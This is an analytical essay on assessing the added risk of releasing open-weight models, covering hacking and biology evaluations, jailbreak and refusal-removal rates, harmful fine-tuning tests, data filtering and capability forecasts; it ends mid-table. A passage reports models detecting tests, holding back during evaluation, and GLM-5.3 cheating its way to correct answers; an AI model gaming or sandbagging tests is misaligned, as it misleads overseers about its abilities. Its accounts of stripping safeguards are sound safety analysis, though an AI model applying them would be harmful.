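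Infrastructure has a similar effect, because companies that host open models and programmers who write software to run them make each new release easier to use than the last. Eiras and colleagues rightly counted this as a benefit, but the same services and software will also be available to run a dangerous model on the day its weights are released.

Dependence may be the hardest to undo. Users downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in one month, according to its Hugging Face page. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open base models underlie a large share of applications, a single flaw can cause many failures at once. Dependence also creates political pressure. Suppose a country's hospitals run on one family of open models and the next version proves dangerous. The developer could withhold it, but the hospitals would be stuck with an ageing version and would have strong reason to demand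 the new one. A near-term assessment would have included the hospitals' savings but not this later pressure.

Early openness can also improve later stages, and the long-term arguments of Eiras and colleagues, on alignment research and the balance of power, depend on this. But those arguments are incompatible with assessing each stage separately. If openness now can make the long term safer, today's decision should account for that, along with any way openness now could make the long term more dangerous.

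### How the 2024 judgements have held up

On cyberattacks, Eiras and colleagues' premise that AI showed no sign of finding new flaws no longer holds. Their other claim, that outside barriers would limit the harm anyway, has held up better, with some important qualifications.

A reported software flaw normally receives an entry, called a CVE, in a shared public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching.

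AI is probably not the only cause. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays an analysis by FIRST, an association of security teams, which also points to changes in how people report flaws. VulnCheck could trace only 1,061 flaws to AI in the data for its mid-year report. Even that smaller figure is enough to contradict the 2024 premise.

The 1.4% figure for the share of flaws that attackers exploit comes from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. In the first half of 2026, the company found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the entries in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers had exploited flaws found by AI at about the same rate, 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%. VulnCheck adds that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its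 programme for finding flaws with AI. These had led to 126 published entries, and attackers had exploited one of them. According to The Next Web, Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

These numbers fit the view that other barriers limit harm. Before an attacker can use a flaw to cause harm, they have to build a working exploit, find a worthwhile target that has the flaw and get past its other defences, and most flaws are not worth that effort. For example, Cisco's security researchers counted 975 flaws in Microsoft's September updates, of which attackers had exploited three (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

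A steady share of a growing total is still a growing number, however. At 1.4%, 48,150 flaws would yield about 670 that attackers exploit, and 100,222 would yield about 1,400. The true increase is probably smaller, because the share was higher in 2025, and estimates of it vary widely:

- The Next Web, using VulnCheck's data, gives a rise of 10% over the previous six months, while published flaws rose 45%.
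- Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%.
- Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found an increase of almost 100%.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that, among flaws that attackers exploit, the median time from publication to exploitation has fallen from 120 days to 80 in a year.

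The share can also make the situation look better than it is. If attackers find a flaw with AI and keep it to themselves, it does not enter the catalogue. When the number of published flaws rises quickly, many are so recent that attackers have not yet had time to use them, which temporarily lowers the share. None of these counts distinguishes open models from closed ones, so they cannot show how much open release in particular has added.

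If few flaws lead to attacks because exploits are hard to build, that barrier may be getting lower, since post-training improved GLM-5.3 most at exploitation. Open models still trailed closed ones in July, when US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off.

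Eiras and colleagues counted tacit know-how, the practical skill that scientists pick up in the laboratory, among the obstacles to biological weapons that lie outside AI. Zhang describes a test of this knowledge that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss. The larger open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The result weakens the assumption that a lack of practical knowledge will hold attackers back, although answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than solving them at the bench, and the controls on dangerous materials remain in place.

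Eiras and colleagues were more accurate about cost, expecting open models to become cheaper to use than closed ones. On a set of tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and scored 60 points, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 and scored 63. Some other closed models cost much less than Opus 5, so the price difference is not always this large.

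| Judgement in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that AI can find unknown flaws | Wrong |
| Other barriers limit harm from cyberattacks | Partly right: attackers exploit few flaws, but the number is rising |
| Practical know-how is a barrier to biological weapons | Weaker than it was, but not refuted |
| Attackers will lose interest in older open models | Unsettled: closed models still lead, but usually by less than a year |
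| Open models will become cheaper to use | Largely right |

The clearest mistake was about what AI could not do. The claims about markets and about physical and commercial obstacles have stayed accurate longer. Five judgements are too few to establish a pattern, but this one would be unsurprising, since model capabilities can change within months, whereas laboratory controls and the economics of crime usually change more slowly. An assessment that relies on outside barriers is therefore likely to stay accurate longer than one that relies on the weakness of current models, provided that someone keeps checking the barriers.

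### A checklist for repairing a staged assessment

An analyst can keep the stages and still correct most of these faults:

1. List the factual premises behind the verdict and set dates for checking them. If one fails, stop relying on the verdict until someone has made the case again without it.
2. Assess each danger separately, and divide it further where skills differ, as with finding flaws and exploiting them.
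3. Name in advance a test result or event that will end the stage for each danger.
4. Test the weights after a serious attempt to make them more dangerous, and leave a margin for training methods that nobody has invented yet.
5. Compare each release with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest models, and set a limit on the total increase.
6. Track the number of harmful events as well as their share, and allow for attacks that nobody has yet detected.
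7. Write down who will come to depend on the release and which later decisions it will make harder, including any good effects it may have on later stages.
8. Ask whether the verdict would survive if the stage ended next year. If it would not, do not use it to justify a release that nobody can reverse.

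## Measuring how much risk one open release adds

Most of those checks depend on an estimate of how much risk one release adds. The usual way to estimate this comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024), which adapted a method that security specialists use to plan defences. In this method, analysts take one kind of misuse at a time, describe the threat, establish how much risk and how much defence already exist without open models, and only then look for evidence of what open models add. They also consider how defenders could respond, and state their assumptions.

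Kapoor and colleagues used this procedure to review seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They wrote that the six might still be right but could not demonstrate an added risk on their own. They then worked through two examples. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts imitate a specific person and few defences looked promising. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so self-interest does not easily explain the finding on faked images.

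The 2024 framework contained little about how to test a model, and most of what other people have added since concerns testing.

| Step | In the 2024 framework | Added since |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attacker | Type of misuse, method, attacker's resources | Standard attacker profiles, written down before testing |
| Fix the baseline | Existing risk and defences | Direct comparison with current open and closed models |
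| Test without hosted safeguards | No specific test | Long hacking tasks run on downloaded weights |
| Test after further training | No specific test | Deliberate attempts to make the model dangerous |
| Judge outside barriers | Existing defences and possible new ones | Limits on risk that depend on how strong defences are |
| State the uncertainty | List of assumptions | Rules for when to test again |

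### The threat and the attacker

"Cyberattack" is too broad a category to assess as a single threat. Finding a software flaw, writing malware and sending fraudulent emails take different skills and face different defences, and Kapoor and colleagues criticise researchers for often treating such threats as one.

The choice of attacker matters as much. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would set these before they run any tests, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer that gets an unwelcome result can decide that no realistic attacker would have had the time or money to achieve it.

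Tse and colleagues use four broader groups: ordinary users who run whatever they can download, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. The person who modifies a model and the person who uses it can belong to different groups. An analyst should therefore assume a strong attacker when assessing how someone could modify the model, and a much weaker one when assessing who might use the result.

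Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it specified unusually clearly what kind of attacker it had in mind. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They also assumed that the attacker could not train an equivalent model from scratch. This last assumption seems right, because an attacker who could do so would gain little from the release.

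### The baseline

Added risk is a difference, so it depends on the alternative as well as on the model. For a single threat, an analyst could write it as

added risk = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks, *p*₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the new model, *p*₀ is the chance that it succeeds with the attacker's best alternative, and *H* is the average harm from a success.

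Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 1.2% succeed with the new model. If the attackers would otherwise have used an existing open model, with a success rate of 1.0%, the release adds two successful attacks. If their only alternative was a closed model whose filters held the rate to 0.1%, the same release adds eleven. The formula can also understate the added risk, because *N* may rise when people can work privately and without fear of losing an account.

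For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model when it came out in June. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, was stronger. Both were well behind the best US closed models, which averaged 76.2% on the ExploitBench hacking test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

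SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model that had its safeguards on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

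| GLM-5.2 compared with | Evidence on hacking | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Open models available in June 2026 | Probably the most capable | Some |
| Kimi K3, an open model from July | 24% against 32% on ExploitBench | Little or none |
| Best closed models, safeguards off | 24% against 76% on ExploitBench | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7, safeguards on | No refusals against near-constant refusals | Potentially large |

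The comparison with closed models without safeguards is the least useful for a release decision, because hardly anyone can use the models that way. The two governments had the safeguards turned off to measure maximum capability, and The Decoder notes that the public can barely reach these capabilities through ordinary interfaces.

A better baseline is whatever each attacker would use if the weights stayed private. For many attackers, this would be an existing open model. Others would try to jailbreak a closed model, and some would succeed. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An analyst should therefore treat a closed model's safeguards as imperfect but not ignore them.

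Using only the latest open models as the baseline has the drawback that small increases accumulate from one release to the next. Any baseline also ages quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading open models only four to seven months behind closed ones in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Evaluators tend to choose baselines that suit them. In June, Anthropic judged the Fable 5 jailbreak against weaker models and found no added risk. In September, when it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3, it emphasised the contrast with Claude models that had their safeguards on, and concluded that attackers had gained a lot. Both comparisons are defensible, and both favoured Anthropic. Readers who want to check an assessment quickly should probably start with its baseline.

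### Testing the weights without hosted safeguards

A tester should run the weights as a downloader would, without the developer's hosted filters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure a faulty set-up was not making the model look weaker than it was.

CAISI measured hacking skill mainly with two tests. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult security puzzles.

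| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals separately and found that they depended heavily on how the task was presented. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, which simply asked it to build an exploit, it never refused in up to 300 turns. Professional defenders build exploits too, so the task does not look criminal. A developer that tested only openly malicious requests would have concluded that the model's safeguards worked fairly well.

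CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because it left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so the test did not measure the model at its most dangerous. As part of the US government, CAISI also has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. But its methods are unusually open, and it reported that GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks better than other Chinese models did.

FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, and an older example shows why. OpenAI's o1 had a lot of dangerous knowledge but refused most dangerous requests. FAR.AI needed both results to reach its conclusion that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled interface, provided that OpenAI kept the weights secure.

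The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 added a longer task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The UK and US institutes published these results on July 23, a few days before the developer planned to release the weights. They could run only a selection of tests because of how the developer hosted the model.

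One success in ten is more worrying than it looks from the average, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders might stop the attacker after the first failed attempt.

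Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 was more alarming. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. This comparison matters less than it seems to, because anyone who runs a private copy can remove the refusals. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of doing so at about $1,200.

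The capability results are more important. Vonk relays that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly in the spring, did so in 56. The gap is 1.5 percentage points. Two equally good models would typically differ by about 2.3 points by chance alone, so this result doesn't show that either model is better. In another trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

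On a set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold. But if the percentages are counts of tasks solved, and GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally capable, all four of their combined successes would go to GLM-5.3 about one time in sixteen, so the result is only suggestive by itself.

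Other evaluators have found much the same thing as Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and would benefit from a general fear of open weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute put the model's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for any openly available model. Z.ai, which had commercial reasons to publish its own scores, also reported a large jump. The claim that GLM-5.3 brought a new level of hacking skill to open models looks solid, even though the best closed models were still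 ahead of it.

### Testing what further training could produce

Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous further training could make gpt-oss. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger of its two versions as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without noticeably reducing its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles and kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test.

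The training improved the model's performance in biology a good deal, partly by removing refusals and partly by improving its use of the browser. The resulting model scored one point above o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. It scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In external tests that OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It fell well short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

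The training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of the attacks on five simulated networks without hints from the researchers. Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

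OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company wanted these tests to show whether an attacker could train the model to High capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group answered no to the first question. On the second, the company found that at least one other open model already scored about as well on most tests.

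OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous than a fair comparison would have. It compared a version of gpt-oss trained to be harmful with rival open models as published. But in biology, the main closed model it used for comparison was a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not use. OpenAI chose it to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If those methods work less well than OpenAI assumed, the release added more risk than the comparison with o3 suggests.

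The hacking result is less reassuring than the biology result. OpenAI's training set was small and contained no real examples of previously unknown flaws. A year later, Z.ai used further training alone to more than triple GLM-5.2's score on one test of exploiting flaws. The two results do not contradict each other, because Z.ai started with a stronger model and used a much wider variety of practice tasks. But they show that a failed attempt to make a model dangerous can reflect weaknesses in the attempt as well as the limits of the model.

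A full worst-case test is also expensive. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the effort to how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. This seems sensible as long as the developer compares the model separately in each dangerous field.

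### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The worst case would be less severe if further training could not easily bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Training a model to refuse requests does not provide this protection, and Tse and colleagues report that methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it rather than remove it. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

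Filtering the training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data with text about biological threats removed. The filtered models resisted regaining this knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text on the subject. They were no worse than the unfiltered models at unrelated tasks.

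These models were small, though. The largest current models have well over a hundred times as many weights, and a larger model might learn more from whatever the filter misses. A web search could also supply what the filter removed.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing its dangerous parts, so this result does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, but a developer still has to test the finished model before claiming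 that filtering offers protection.

Tse and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established which training material produces which abilities. Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised and rare, so a developer can remove it and still have a useful model. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, and a model without that skill would have little commercial value.

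A newer approach is modular training, which confines a subject to one part of the model so that the developer can delete that part before release. Shilov and colleagues tested a version of it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They let text labelled as biology change only a reserved group of weights, which they removed after training. The method worked better than filtering when some of the labels were wrong, and restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a standard method of making a finished model forget. But they used a small model trained on Wikipedia. If the method works at the scale of a frontier model, a developer could keep the full model for vetted users and publish the reduced one.

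### Barriers and defences outside the model

An analyst can estimate risk from a test score only by considering what else an attacker needs. For example, Wallace and colleagues calculated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public source code for flaws can make that many attempts, because the work happens on a private computer and nobody notices the failures, but an attacker on a live network probably can't, because hundreds of failed attempts would alert the defenders.

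In biology, the corresponding barrier is laboratory work. To test this, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used that were not available online. The scientists described what would happen if someone got a step wrong, and the model had to find the mistake. This is closer to real work than a textbook question, but it still measures only the model's advice.

Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the security incident that involved OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. The disagreement is partly about how quickly defenders can act. A model that finds flaws helps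 organisations more if they install patches quickly, but it helps attackers in the meantime if patching takes months. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from flaw-finding to be low on the explicit assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

Actual attacks would be better evidence than any test. The hosting company Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. That counts against the most dramatic predictions, which implied quick and visible damage, but it is weak evidence against slower or hidden harm. Criminals rarely announce which model they used. A company can search its logs for misuse of a closed model, but it has no records of private copies for investigators to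 request.

### What the tests leave uncertain

Test scores can be too low because the tester failed to draw out the model's full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without a few lines of formatting instructions that Z.ai recommended. Better tools and months of practice could make a much larger difference. An attacker also needs only one method that works and can keep looking for it after testing ends.

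Scores can also be too high, for instance when a model was trained on a public test's questions. On a well-known public programming test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and GPT-5.5 at 81.0%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The tests measure somewhat different skills, but an analyst who saw only the public test's scores would have thought the models nearly equal.

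Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that holds back during a test will seem safer than it is, and one that finds a shortcut to the answer will seem more skilled than it is. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 took such shortcuts in some of Irregular's tests. Testers can catch shortcuts by reading the record of what the model did. Holding back is harder to detect, although training a copy specifically to succeed at dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did, should leave it less room to do so.

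Another common mistake is to apply evidence from one field to another. GLM-5.2 came within about four points of GPT-5.5 on a test of advanced science questions but scored only about half as much on ExploitBench. Harmful training improved gpt-oss's performance in biology but barely changed it in hacking. The September findings on GLM-5.3 cover only hacking, so they don't show whether the model is dangerous in biology. Even within hacking, ExploitBench covers only one component of one browser, and skill there may not carry over to attacking the equipment that runs a power station.

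This makes it easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, a point Zhang takes from the machine learning professor David Krueger. Getting a model to do something proves that it can, but if testers fail, the model may be incapable or nobody may have found the right method yet.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that even a good estimate from their framework cannot settle a release decision, because the framework does not weigh added risk against benefits and cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. An accurate result therefore includes the conditions under which it holds. For example, OpenAI concluded roughly that, compared with the open models of August 2025, gpt-oss added little risk in biology or hacking from attackers who could spend a few million dollars on the training methods of that time.

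## Estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive and spread

Conclusions like this one go out of date as models and training methods improve, so a developer also needs some idea of how quickly that will happen. It has to estimate when any model will first reach a given dangerous capability, which will probably happen inside a company that keeps its weights private, and when an open-weight model will match it. The time between these two dates is the capability lag. Analysts can measure past lags fairly well, but they have much less evidence for forecasting when a capability will first appear.

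### Forecasts of arrival

Expert surveys give a very wide range of dates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

Forecasting platforms have tended to give earlier dates. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit a prediction, the average estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five within four years, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025).

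People close to the leading laboratories now discuss even earlier dates. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI's help. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used a simple model in February 2026 to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Nine months later, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away.

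These forecasts concern different events, and none is about weapons or hacking. Capabilities advance at different speeds, so a predicted date for AGI is a poor substitute for a forecast of the specific capability a developer is worried about.

AI may become skilled at hacking before it becomes skilled at making biological weapons, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. An exploit either works or fails within minutes, whereas a laboratory experiment can take weeks. METR's latest tests fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models keep improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker at those that need judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

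Dangerous capabilities can also arrive gradually, with no clear date of arrival. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes people without a scientific background trying to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of succeeding, compared with those who had only the internet. This is a substantial gain, but a feasible protocol is still some way from a weapon.

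### Whether progress is speeding up

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, testers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text based on the fragments before it, then average the results.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Cotra and Denain analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones,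 as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

A change that sudden could have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep line partly reflects a one-time gain from clearing a backlog. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

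Loss also does not capture improvements made after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and emphasised that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The improvements that loss leaves out can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149.

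Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer who could perfectly forecast next year's loss would therefore still not know when models will be able to, for example, take over a well-defended network.

According to Mowshowitz, METR also assessed acceleration inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and states that much of this evidence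 had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic was adopting the same technique on a large scale a year later, each company had one speed-up, and AI-run research isn't needed to explain either one. The two accounts lead to different forecasts because a new training technique raises the pace once, while AI that improves AI research could keep raising it.

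Google reported less acceleration in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This does not contradict METR's finding, because the companies may differ and automating one step of a process may barely shorten the whole. But it is a reason not to assume that every frontier developer is seeing steep acceleration.

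Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds mixed evidence of acceleration. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, based on a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, fitted a single straight line. The acceleration may be greatest in the kinds of work that developers train models to do.

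AI progress is probably faster than it was in 2023, at least in fields where computers can check the answers. Whether it will stay fast depends on its causes, and there is not yet enough public evidence to tell them apart.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have made large errors, both overestimating and underestimating the pace of AI progress. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. More recent errors have mostly been underestimates. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022, and the actual score was 50%. Grace and colleagues' date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey a year before.

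Extending a trend has also been unreliable. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. By mid-2025, models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert just over an hour, and this length was doubling about every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time and said its report was not a forecast. Extending the trend would have put the length at about three hours by mid-2026. In July 2026, the two strongest closed models completed the simulated 20-hour attack in most of their attempts. That attack was on a single undefended network, so the result is not comparable with results from a broad set of tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the old trend was too slow.

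Much of the gain came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. A trend line fitted to several years of results can be accurate on average and still fail to predict such a sudden jump. A defender who reviewed the situation once a year could have learned of it eleven months late.

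The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has held up better than many recent forecasts of very fast progress. Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. One indicator at one company does not show that the rest of the scenario is accurate.

### Measuring the capability lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an analyst takes an open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model that performed as well, and counts the time between their releases. AISI did this for hacking in July 2026, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it considered most likely to be the strongest.

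Its main evidence came from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what compiled software does. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens in each attempt. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical experience in cybersecurity | Tasks |
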